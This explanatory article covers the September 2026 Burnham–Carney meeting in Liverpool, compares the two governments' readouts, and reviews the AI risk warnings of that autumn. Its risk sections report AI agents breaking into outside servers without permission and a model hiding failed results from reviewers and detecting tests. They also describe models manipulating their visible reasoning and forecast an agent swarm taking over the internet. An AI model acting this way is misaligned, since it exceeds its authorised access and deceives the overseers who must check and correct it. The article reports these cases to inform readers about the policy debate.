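# The Burnham–Carney meeting in Liverpool, September 2026, on AI, online safety and defence

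## The meeting in Liverpool and its setting

On 16 September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, met in person for the first time. They talked for about 45 minutes at Hill Dickinson Stadium in Liverpool, the home of Everton Football Club, and then watched Everton play Wolverhampton Wanderers in the League Cup. They discussed subjects including artificial intelligence (AI), trade, military cooperation, defence financing, and online safety, which means protecting internet users, especially children, from illegal or harmful content and services. That evening, each government published its own short account of the meeting, known as a readout. The two readouts and a few remarks the leaders made in front of photographers are the main public record of the conversation.

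Carney stopped briefly in Liverpool during a trip to Europe that was chiefly meant to build closer ties with the European Union. Canada's trade talks with the United States had collapsed a few weeks earlier. Carney spent the morning of 16 September in Strasbourg, where the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed that Canada become the EU's first "associate member". Burnham had been in office for eight weeks.

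### The evening at the stadium

Barlow's *Andy Burnham joined by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Everton match*, written for the Press Association, a British news agency, gives the fullest description of the evening. Burnham received Carney in the directors' clubroom, in front of British and Canadian flags. He called him a "great progressive leader" and said they had opportunities to work together on defence and AI. Carney replied that the countries could "build together" in areas including values around AI. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada seeks full membership in U.K.-led military coalition* (2026), Burnham also mentioned trade and spoke of recent "positive developments" between the two countries. Both men raised AI unprompted and in public at the very start, but neither report records them saying anything specific about it. The most definite news of the evening was that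 Canada had formally applied to join the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led rapid-response military coalition of ten northern European states.

Burnham's father, Roy, who had Alzheimer's disease, had died earlier that week, and Everton showed his photograph on the stadium's big screens before the match. Carney had lost his father to the same disease, and both leaders wore the Alzheimer's Society's forget-me-not. Carney recalled that his first Everton match was the 1989 FA Cup semi-final, played on the same day as the Hillsborough disaster, the crush at the other semi-final that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. He commended Burnham for helping to bring "justice and closure" after the disaster. The two then put on blue and white scarves and went out to the stands. Everton won 1–0 with an 80th-minute goal, and the prime ministers hugged.

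This suggests that the two will find it easy to call each other, though it is not evidence about policy. Burnham said he was glad to have somebody to "commiserate" with about Everton at meetings of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

### The two prime ministers

Burnham, previously mayor of Greater Manchester, took office on 20 July 2026. He became prime minister through a leadership contest in the governing Labour Party, not a general election, after the party forced out his predecessor, Keir Starmer. He is the fourth British prime minister in four years, after Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak and Starmer, according to the Canadian Press' *Carney to meet UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham for first time* (2026). This turnover is a nuisance for a partner government, because work that depends on the two leaders' interest has to start again with each new prime minister.

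Carney knew Britain well before he entered politics. He was governor of the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020, after running the Bank of Canada, and became an Everton supporter after moving to the country. He became prime minister of Canada in March 2025 as leader of the Liberal Party and won a general election the following month. By September 2026 the conflict with the United States affected much of what he did at home. On the Monday and Tuesday of the week of the Liverpool meeting, he hosted Canada's first investment summit in Toronto to attract capital from elsewhere, and he left for Strasbourg on the Tuesday afternoon. His European plans had also raised the question of whether Canada would escape dependence on one large neighbour only to let another limit its sovereignty. *PM Carney heading to Europe to boost alliances* (Aiello, 2026) cites a senior government source who said his plans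 would do the opposite.

In 2026, Carney was best known abroad for his January speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He urged middle powers, states with real influence but far less than the United States or China, to work together to gain leverage that none has alone. "When we only negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness," he said, as quoted in Gillies (2026), *EU chief Ursula von der Leyen says she wants Canada to become*, for the Associated Press. President Donald Trump responded with a personal rebuke. Britain is also a middle power in Carney's sense, and his argument about trade applies to AI with little change.

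The two men first spoke as prime ministers by telephone on 22 July, two days after Burnham took office. Defence takes up the largest part of the British readout, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with Prime Minister Carney* (2026). Burnham welcomed Canada's entry as an observer into the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the British, Italian and Japanese project to build a new fighter aircraft. The leaders also discussed two schemes for financing defence, and agreed to step up work between the two schemes. Canada champions the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank (DSRB), a multilateral bank that would lend cheaply for defence, while Britain leads the Multilateral Defence Mechanism (MDM), a proposal for financing joint purchases of military equipment. The leaders touched on trade as well, and Burnham said he hoped to "roll out the blue carpet" for Carney at an Everton game, blue being the club's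 colour.

AI is absent from that readout. Eight weeks later it was on the published agenda, and both leaders mentioned it in their opening remarks. Readouts are selective, so AI may well have come up in July, but defence looks like the older and better developed part of the relationship between the two offices. The defence work already included named projects, and Canada was taking part in one of them.

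### Why Carney was in Europe

Trade talks between Canada and the United States broke down in late August after Carney rejected terms that he said would weaken Canadian sovereignty. The two countries then exchanged new tariffs, and Canada's counter-tariffs, on billions of dollars' worth of American products, took effect on 8 September. Trump again spoke of Canada as the 51st American state. In the week before Carney's trip, he also posted a map on which the American flag covered all of North America, as well as Greenland, Iceland and some French territories. European leaders called the post inappropriate, and it gave Canada and several European countries a shared complaint. Aiello reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, would meet Carney straight after the trip, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland.

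The collapse of the talks in August made Carney's existing policy of seeking closer ties with Europe urgent, but the trip was not simply a reaction to it. Burnham's invitation dated from July. Carney's office announced the visit to Strasbourg on 26 August, as Baxter (2026) reported in *Carney to address European Parliament, attend State of the Union address*, but he had been seeking closer ties for much longer. His June trip to Paris and Dublin was his ninth visit to the continent since he was sworn in, according to Morrison (2026) in *Carney to visit Paris, Dublin ahead of G7 summit in French Alps*.

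Canada hoped for more from Europe than new customers. Tommaso Pavone, a professor of European politics at the University of Toronto, told Aiello that the country needed an alternative partner for trade and security, and for promoting its "digital sovereignty" and maintaining its "regulatory autonomy". Digital sovereignty is, roughly, a country's control over the data and computer systems it relies on. Regulatory autonomy is its freedom to write its own rules, including rules for technology companies, even if a stronger state would prefer it didn't.

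Von der Leyen made her offer in the State of the Union address, the Commission president's annual speech on the EU's priorities for the coming year. She told Carney, who was sitting in the front row, "I would like to work with you on opening the door" for Canada to become the EU's first associate member, and European lawmakers gave him a standing ovation. No country has held that status before, and neither Gillies nor Xinhua's *Von der Leyen proposes opening EU door to Canada* (2026) reported what rights or duties would come with it. In the days before the trip, Carney had tried to make clear that Canada did not want to become a full or even an associate member of the EU, and that he wanted a "unique" alliance instead. Von der Leyen's offer is therefore best read as a significant political gesture whose legal content has yet to be defined.

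The more concrete part of her offer was an "Alliance for the Future". It would build on CETA, the existing free-trade agreement between Canada and the EU, and extend cooperation to fields including defence production, energy, critical minerals, the Arctic, AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. On 30 October, at a summit in Montréal, Carney launched the alliance with von der Leyen and António Costa, the president of the European Council. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint Statement* (2026) gives its aim as "a common prosperity and economic security space", a phrase von der Leyen had used in Strasbourg six weeks earlier.

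Britain, which left the EU in 2020, was not part of that bargain, but von der Leyen also proposed a European Security Council that would bring EU leaders together with partners including Canada, Norway, Ukraine and Britain. She called for stricter bans on children's use of social media as well. Carney therefore heard about AI, defence and children's online safety from the EU, a much larger negotiating partner than Britain, on the morning before he arrived in Liverpool.

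Carney was back in Strasbourg the next day to address the European Parliament. Global News' *Read a transcript of Carney's speech to the European Parliament* summarises the speech as a pitch for cooperation in AI, critical minerals and defence. He also attacked large technology companies. In the official text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney delivers an address to the European Parliament* (2026), he said that technology platforms "increasingly seek to act as sovereign powers" and accused them of wanting to dictate regulation or get around it, to control people's data, and to "steal our children's childhoods". This is much harsher than the British readout of the night before, in which the two leaders agree that governments and the technology sector should work together. The two positions are compatible, since a government may need the help of companies it distrusts, but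 the Liverpool readout alone gives too mild an idea of Carney's view.

### The agenda and frontier AI

Several days before the Liverpool meeting, Carney's office announced that the topics would be defence and security, energy, AI and critical minerals. Critical minerals are raw materials, such as lithium and rare earths, that batteries, electronics and weapons require and that few countries supply. The list reported by The Canadian Press did not include online safety, which appeared later in the official British summary of the meeting.

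A few days before the meeting, Burnham's spokesperson had welcomed leading AI companies' willingness to talk openly about the dangers of their products, according to *UK and Canada discuss AI risks and defence ties* (2026), a Dominican Republic Post reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The spokesperson wanted policy "grounded in evidence rather than speculation" and said existing regulation might not remain sufficient as the technology advanced.

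The systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and answer questions across many subjects, whereas older software did a single job. As the technology improves, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may be unremarkable the next. Carney's office used a looser term in its readout of the meeting. *Prime Minister Carney meets with Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2026) says the leaders agreed to deepen cooperation on "frontier technologies", and gives AI as the only example.

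The leading developers of frontier AI are American and Chinese, so most of the firms Burnham and Carney want to influence are foreign. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses, but it is not among the leading developers. According to the Al Jazeera report, neither country had a dedicated AI law in September 2026. Either parliament could pass one that sets conditions for what these firms sell to British or Canadian users, but it would have much less control over how a company in California or Hangzhou trains a model or when that company decides the model is safe enough to release.

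This is close to the position Carney described at Davos, though here the other side includes a handful of companies as well as the hegemon. Cooperation between Britain and Canada improves the odds somewhat, since a company may find it harder to ignore two governments that ask for the same thing. But even together the two countries make up a modest share of the world market for AI, and a company that disliked their terms could delay a product there and keep selling it in the United States.

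## What the two governments say was agreed

The public record of what Burnham and Carney agreed about AI is one sentence in each government's readout, and the two sentences don't match. How much that matters depends on what kind of document a readout is.

### Readouts and more formal documents

A readout is in effect a press release and has no legal force. Officials in a leader's office write it, usually within hours of the meeting, and decide what to include. The two offices may consult each other beforehand, but neither needs the other's approval. A readout is therefore good evidence of what one government wanted people to know about a meeting, but weaker evidence of what the other leader accepted.

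The two sides negotiate a joint statement as a single text, so each endorses every sentence. Most joint statements are political promises rather than legal ones, but they can be quite exact. Starmer and the Prime Minister of Canada issued one in Ottawa on 15 June 2025, covering subjects from semiconductors to border security. They set up a trade working group and gave it six months to report back to them both, so anyone could check in December whether it had.

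A memorandum of understanding, which representatives of both sides sign, usually gives more practical detail, such as which bodies will work together and on what. British and Canadian officials normally treat one as a serious promise without legal force, and they write "will" where a treaty would use "shall". IT Brief UK reported on a memorandum between the two countries under which officials planned to coordinate research on AI safety. Governments also sign memoranda with companies, and the June 2025 statement announced two with Cohere, one for each country.

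A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, and it often requires new domestic legislation. For example, Carney promised in June 2025 to seek a law that would let Canada ratify Britain's entry into the CPTPP, a trade pact made up mostly of Pacific countries. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2025), a readout of a meeting that September, described ratification as still to come.

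A document's title does not settle its legal status. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended a binding agreement. But those ministers had signed the same document. Neither readout of the Liverpool meeting mentions or links to a joint statement, and there appears to have been none.

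### The two texts compared

Carney's office published its readout first, time-stamped 16:09, presumably Ottawa time (21:09 in Liverpool). The British readout, 10 Downing Street's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2026), followed at 22:47. The British readout is about 130 words long and the Canadian one about 230.

| Subject | British readout | Canadian readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The leaders discussed its "opportunities and challenges" | The leaders agreed to deepen cooperation on frontier technologies, including "safe and responsible" AI |
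| Technology companies | The leaders agreed on the importance of governments and the technology sector working together | Nothing |
| Online safety | One of the aims of that work with the technology sector | Nothing |
| Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) | Nothing | Carney announced Canada's application and welcomed British support for it |
| Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) | Burnham welcomed Canada as the first observer nation | The leaders discussed industrial cooperation through the programme |
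| Defence finance | The leaders discussed the "complementary work" of the British and Canadian schemes | Nothing |
| British Army training unit at Suffield, Alberta | Nothing | The two countries are still working towards a permanent arrangement |
| Trade and the economy | The leaders stressed close ties with European partners, particularly on trade and defence | The leaders stressed stronger economic cooperation |

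Downing Street's sentence on AI is about companies and governments in general. Carney's office wrote about Britain and Canada cooperating and did not mention companies. Both descriptions can be true of the same 45-minute conversation, but they differ on who is supposed to work with whom.

The two offices also used the word "agreed" differently. Downing Street said the leaders agreed "on the importance of" something, which is a shared opinion. The Canadian Prime Minister's office used stronger wording, saying they agreed to act, by deepening cooperation. Neither text gives a date, a budget or a responsible body for AI.

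Neither readout contains the word "risk". The closest terms in the British one are "challenges" and "shared concerns", and it does not make clear what the concerns are or whether the two leaders share them with each other or with the companies. The Canadian phrase "safe and responsible" implies only that AI could be otherwise. Downing Street was not avoiding the word "risk" in general, since Burnham's spokesperson had used it days earlier in remarks on AI companies carried by the Dominican Republic Post. An official may simply have chosen "challenges" because it is blander, so little can be inferred from it.

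The technology sector is mentioned only in the British sentence about AI and online safety. A separate paragraph on defence covers GCAP and the two finance schemes, and the "defence industrial cooperation" in the Canadian readout also refers to GCAP. The Liverpool texts therefore give no evidence of a plan to bring AI companies into British–Canadian defence work. The June 2025 joint statement came much closer, because in it Starmer and Carney linked the Cohere memoranda to the use of AI tools in security and intelligence.

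Some of the omissions are odd. The British readout leaves out Canada's application to the JEF, even though Britain leads the force. Only Downing Street mentioned the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, which Canada champions. Downing Street may have thought the JEF announcement was Carney's to make, or that it should not get ahead of the other nine members, but this is a guess. Canada's silence on the bank is harder to explain, but it probably does not signal a quarrel. Before Burnham took office, the Prime Minister of Canada had published a joint text in which the two countries found "a high degree of complementarity" between the schemes, so Downing Street was repeating a settled position when it used the word "complementary".

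Neither readout mentions energy or critical minerals, although Carney's office had announced beforehand that the leaders would discuss both. The leaders may have run out of time, or they may have discussed both subjects and had nothing to report.

### How news reports changed the wording

Most people who heard about the meeting will have read a news report rather than a readout, and several reports changed the readouts' meaning. *Canada moves to join UK-led military coalition* (Güldoğan, 2026), published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, preserved it. Güldoğan attributed the defence news to Carney's office and, "separately", the AI discussion to Downing Street, in almost the original words.

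Al Jazeera's report, as reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, departed further from the British statement. Its headline said the leaders had discussed "AI risks", and its text said they agreed that the state and the industry "must partner", both to keep people safe online and to "counter the risks of AI". Al Jazeera attributed all this to a statement from the British prime minister's office. But "must partner" turns an agreement on the importance of working together into a demand. "Shared concerns" may well have meant risks, but the report presents that interpretation as Downing Street's own statement. Al Jazeera also called the two defence finance schemes "competing", where Downing Street had called them complementary. That could be a fair judgement, but it was not the British government's.

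The headline of the Brussels Times' *Canada joins European defense alliance Joint Expeditionary Force* (2026) is wrong. Canada had only applied to join, as the article's opening reports. The article states that the two countries "are also working together" on the safe and responsible use of AI. This was true, but it leaves out the agreement to deepen that cooperation, which was the only thing the readout from Carney's office presented as new.

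Ladurantaye (2026) wrote in *Canada formally applies to join UK-led Joint Expeditionary Force*, for the trade publication Vanguard Defence, that Burnham "welcomed the UK's support" for Canada's bid, but according to the readout it was Carney who did so. The article is more useful than most on what the application means, because it explains that the existing members have to approve it and have given no timetable.

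Reuters covered the evening in at least two stories. The first, about the JEF, ran as The Straits Times' *Canada applies to join UK-led military coalition* (2026). It reports the application accurately but does not mention AI. This may be partly because it appeared at 21:58 British time, 49 minutes before Downing Street published its readout, though the Canadian sentence on AI was already available. The second story covered AI and online safety. A sixty-word digest of it, BriefTea's *Britain and Canada agree to work together on AI and online safety*, keeps the phrase "shared concerns" and describes tech firms and governments tackling them. The digest's headline, however, merges the two readouts. Carney's office said Britain and Canada had agreed to cooperate on AI, and Downing Street said governments and companies should work together on online safety. Neither office said the two countries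 had agreed to work together on online safety.

### AI in the earlier Starmer–Carney meetings

Carney met Starmer several times in the fifteen months before the Liverpool meeting, and the accounts of those earlier meetings show how much of the September wording was new.

The most detailed commitments came in Ottawa in June 2025. In their joint statement, the two leaders promised to "deepen and explore new collaborations on frontier AI systems" in support of national security. The main means was a partnership agreement between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute, the two governments' bodies for work on the safety of advanced AI. The Canadian Prime Minister's separate readout of the meeting also listed that agreement and the Cohere memoranda.

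AI then featured less in the leaders' public accounts. The UK Government readout of 26 September 2025 covers Russian incursions into NATO airspace, Gaza, trade and the Women's Rugby World Cup final, but not AI. In November 2025, after a meeting at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, the Prime Minister of Canada listed AI, between trade and clean energy, among the subjects on which the two countries were deepening their relationship, but gave no details. AI was absent again from both governments' accounts of talks at Downing Street on 16 March 2026. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2026) is mostly about the Middle East, the Strait of Hormuz and Ukraine. The Prime Minister of Canada's account from the same day covers much the same subjects and adds the proposed defence bank. Wars dominated that meeting, so the omission is weak evidence that either government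 had lost interest in AI.

Work also continued below the level of the leaders. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) records a December meeting at which Canada's minister Evan Solomon and Britain's Ian Murray discussed AI safety, data policy and commercial digital infrastructure.

The Canadian sentence from Liverpool adds little to what Carney and Starmer promised in June 2025. "Deepen cooperation on frontier technologies" is broader and vaguer than the earlier promise, and it does not mention the institutes. The passage on Suffield also adds little. In June 2025 the two countries said they would "work towards a new permanent arrangement" for the training unit, and in September 2026 they said they "continue to work toward" one.

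The British sentence adds online safety and the idea that governments and the technology sector in general should address shared concerns about AI. Neither appears in the June 2025 joint statement or in the British readouts of September 2025 and March 2026. The only company those texts mention is Cohere, as a partner and a business to support. This change of subject fits what Burnham's spokesperson had been saying about AI companies that week. It is less clear how far Carney shares the emphasis, because his office did not report it.

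### What would break the agreement

One way to judge how much two governments have agreed is to identify what would break the agreement. For the trade working group of June 2025, that would clearly be failing to report within six months.

It is hard to think of anything realistic that either government could do to contradict Downing Street's sentence on AI. A government would have to declare that cooperation with technology companies was unimportant, or refuse to deal with them at all. Both governments could still truthfully say that they believed in working with the sector if Britain passed a strict AI law and Canada passed none, if Canada signed a safety agreement with a large developer without inviting Britain to take part, or if neither government did anything.

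Carney's version is a little easier to break, because Britain would plainly not be deepening cooperation if it withdrew from the partnership between the two institutes. Merely carrying on as before would arguably fall short too, but nobody could prove it because the readout gives no starting point or deadline. Burnham could also reply that the sentence came from Carney's office.

British support for Canada's application to the JEF is the easiest claim to test in either text, though it is unrelated to AI. If Britain opposed the application, it would contradict the support that Carney welcomed, and the other nine members would know. The British readout does not mention this support, so the written evidence for it in the two texts comes from the Canadian side.

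The AI sentences could still be useful. Officials can cite a leader's public words when they ask for staff or money, and vague statements sometimes lead to projects. In June 2025, Starmer and Carney announced a joint commitment to develop secure transatlantic quantum communications. By December, the Canadian Space Agency was inviting expressions of interest in support of that work, according to the Government of Canada. But that commitment had a specific aim and was backed by a joint text. Officials would first have to settle what the two countries meant to do on AI before they could make similar progress after Liverpool.

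## Which AI risks were under discussion

Downing Street never explained the "shared concerns" mentioned in its readout, so any account of them is inference. The best evidence is public statements made around the time of the meeting, some by the two governments and many by AI companies.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. It was the first to cross a threshold that OpenAI calls "critical" cybersecurity capability, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in an essay, *An Alien Mind*, that he strongly expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. He feared that "no one is prepared for the consequences".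 In his view no company had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they shared minimum safety standards.

OpenAI was also using AI to speed up its own research, the development that worried its chief scientist, Pachocki. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, reported that the company published an account of this over the same holiday weekend. Pachocki said that a company has to automate its research to stay at the frontier, but he did not think that greatly accelerating the field was necessarily the right choice collectively. This collective action problem was one reason companies were asking governments to step in.

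Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, resigned on 9 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with the fate of humanity. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves and work together, might be able to seize control of computers across the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed a three-part plan to slow the industry down, and Anthropic committed itself to the first part without waiting for its rivals, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, noted that Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin at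 once. In June the company had already urged developers to consider slowing down or pausing, as the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) records.

Microsoft had a smaller part in this. On the day of the Liverpool meeting, *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026, Fox Business) listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies raising alarms. Microsoft executives took a more definite position on 28 September, when they joined others from the industry in asking policymakers to watch how far AI systems were improving themselves.

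A few days before the meeting, Burnham's spokesperson welcomed the companies' openness and referred to "the risks as well as the opportunities", according to a reprint in the Dominican Republic Post. The spokesperson's call for evidence could support either waiting or spending more on testing. The doubt about existing rules pointed more clearly towards a change of policy, because since 2023 Britain had left AI to the existing regulators of each sector. A committee of MPs raised a similar doubt in questions about an OpenAI security incident that summer, published by UK Parliament, when it asked whether the government still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient.

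Less evidence is available about Canada's position. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, argued in his first speech in the job for less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. He discussed AI safety with his British counterpart that December. Carney's attack on technology platforms in Strasbourg concerned how companies behave and did not depend on the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

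The British readout's phrase "opportunities and challenges" is close to the spokesperson's pairing of risks and opportunities, so Burnham's "concerns" were probably the ones the companies had just raised, chiefly hacking and loss of control. It is much less certain that Carney had the same risks in mind.

### Misuse, loss of control and ordinary use

People who talk about "AI risk" may mean any of three different things.

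Misuse is when a person sets out to do harm with an AI system and the system does what that person wants. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had blocked other attempts at misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons.

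Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest case so far came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, running inside the company, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI called this a "significant security incident". Days later Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. These episodes only partly fit the definition. The agents did things that nobody had asked for, but the companies evidently regained control, and some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

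Ordinary use of AI can harm society without any crime or malfunction. A data centre uses electricity and land even if every customer means well and every model works as intended. Much of the harm to chatbot users, especially children, also comes from ordinary use. Military use is harder to classify, because an army that selects targets with AI is using the product as intended, and whether that counts as harm depends on one's view of the war.

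Pachocki expects the line between misuse and loss of control to blur. A capable agent that someone has trained and instructed to do harm may go beyond what that person intended, and that person may be unable to stop it.

Britain and Canada can do more about some of these risks than others. Police, network defenders and the companies that run the models can act against misuse. Harm from ordinary use falls under domestic law, like harm from cars or medicines. Loss of control is harder for both governments to address because the companies best placed to prevent it are mostly abroad.

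### How AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement would make loss of control more likely, and it is what most alarmed Pachocki. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes it as a feedback loop that compounds. In outline:

1. Researchers at an AI company give their best model part of the work of making the next one, such as writing code or running experiments.
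2. The company trains a new model that includes the resulting improvements.
3. The new model is better at AI research than the old one, so it can take over more of the work.
4. The company repeats the process, and each round begins with a more capable researcher than the last.

Many companies in other industries use AI for something like the first step, and it does not lead to a runaway process. Whether it does depends on how much of the work still needs a person. If people have to do one fifth of the work on a new model, development can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly, because the human fifth takes as long as before. If the human share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times, and if it falls to zero, this limit disappears. Other limits would remain, such as chip supply and the time experiments take, though Pachocki expects AI to improve the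 computing hardware as well.

People would also understand less of what was happening. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers call this text the chain of thought. OpenAI checks it for signs that a model is misbehaving, and avoids training models on its content so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without writing anything down. A company that automated its research under these conditions would be giving work to systems it was less and less able to check.

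### Evidence after the meeting

On 16 September the two leaders had the companies' essays and the summer's incidents to go on. More evidence came out later that autumn.

First, on 28 September, more than 20 industry leaders and researchers, including Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper warning of an "intelligence explosion", a sudden acceleration in AI progress that outruns society's ability to adapt. 凤凰网's *20余名行业领袖示警"智能爆炸"* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says they described the evidence that software alone could drive such an explosion as preliminary. They wanted governments to find out how far the leading companies had automated their research, supervise the data centres used for this work more closely, and prepare emergency plans. They also warned that the chance to act might be gone once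 the process had begun, a warning quoted in the headline of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

Two months later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, and he had it published the next day. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating development. Their central judgement, quoted in Self's (2026) *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

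*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the figures behind this. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought. These results are discouraging for plans to have AI systems supervise each other. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

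Burnham took the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and told them the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". This was a marked change from eleven weeks earlier, in September, when his spokesperson had asked for evidence rather than speculation. He also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

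### AI and cyberattacks

The warnings about hacking are the easiest to check, because hacking is already happening. Pachocki wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that defenders had only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available.

In the last full week of November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, forced some of its services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Self reported this as confirmation, which is too strong. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, shows that investigations were still going on, and Burnham ordered an urgent one into the cause. If he is right, the attack was a case of misuse and provides little evidence about whether AI systems will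 escape control.

Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times report gives neither the number of attacks nor a definition of "AI-assisted", so the claim is hard to assess. Some of the rise could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

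The government's response has mostly been ordinary cybersecurity. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether government services should come under the same rules, a question the attack on the department had made more pressing.

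### The sceptics' case

President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports both remarks, along with the suspicion that the companies stand to gain from their warnings. Neither remark addresses the evidence, but there is a more serious sceptical argument.

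Sceptics point out that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that other eminent people have issued similar warnings ever since. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, but nobody paused and no catastrophe followed. Sceptics can add that the July break-ins happened in tests with some guardrails off, that AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, and that AISI itself is highly uncertain. Slowing down a useful technology on this basis would do real harm, and more if China did not slow down too.

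Some of this holds up, since nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement is under way. But the warnings are less speculative now than they were in 2023. Several companies' models have broken into other organisations' systems without being instructed to. Because guardrails were missing, these incidents are weaker evidence about the products that companies sell, but they are still evidence of what the models will do when containment fails. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's agents had acted against the spirit of the values they had been taught. The share of research led by AI at Anthropic also grew more than 26-fold in six months.

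Whether the warnings are premature is harder to settle. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, a government that waits for proof will get it too late. But anyone can make the same argument at any time about almost any danger, and it doesn't show how much precaution is enough. The argument is more useful when someone specifies in advance which numbers would justify which measures. One obvious candidate is the share of research that AI leads, which a government could ask companies to report regularly.

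Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raises a different objection, which none of the measurements address. She argues that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, and points out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. This could be true even if every warning about self-improvement proved correct, because ministers have limited time and attention. The Liverpool readouts do at least include online safety, a present-day problem, alongside the unspecified concerns about AI.

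Amodei's forecast can be checked soonest, since six to twelve months from his essay is March to September 2027. He said only that a swarm might be able to take over the internet by then, and that companies could prevent this with safeguards, so the absence of a takeover would not prove him wrong.

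## Online safety in Britain and Canada

Online safety is the only subject in Downing Street's sentence about technology companies on which a regulator could already impose fines. Neither country has a general AI law, but Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and an online safety bill was before Canada's Parliament when Burnham and Carney met.

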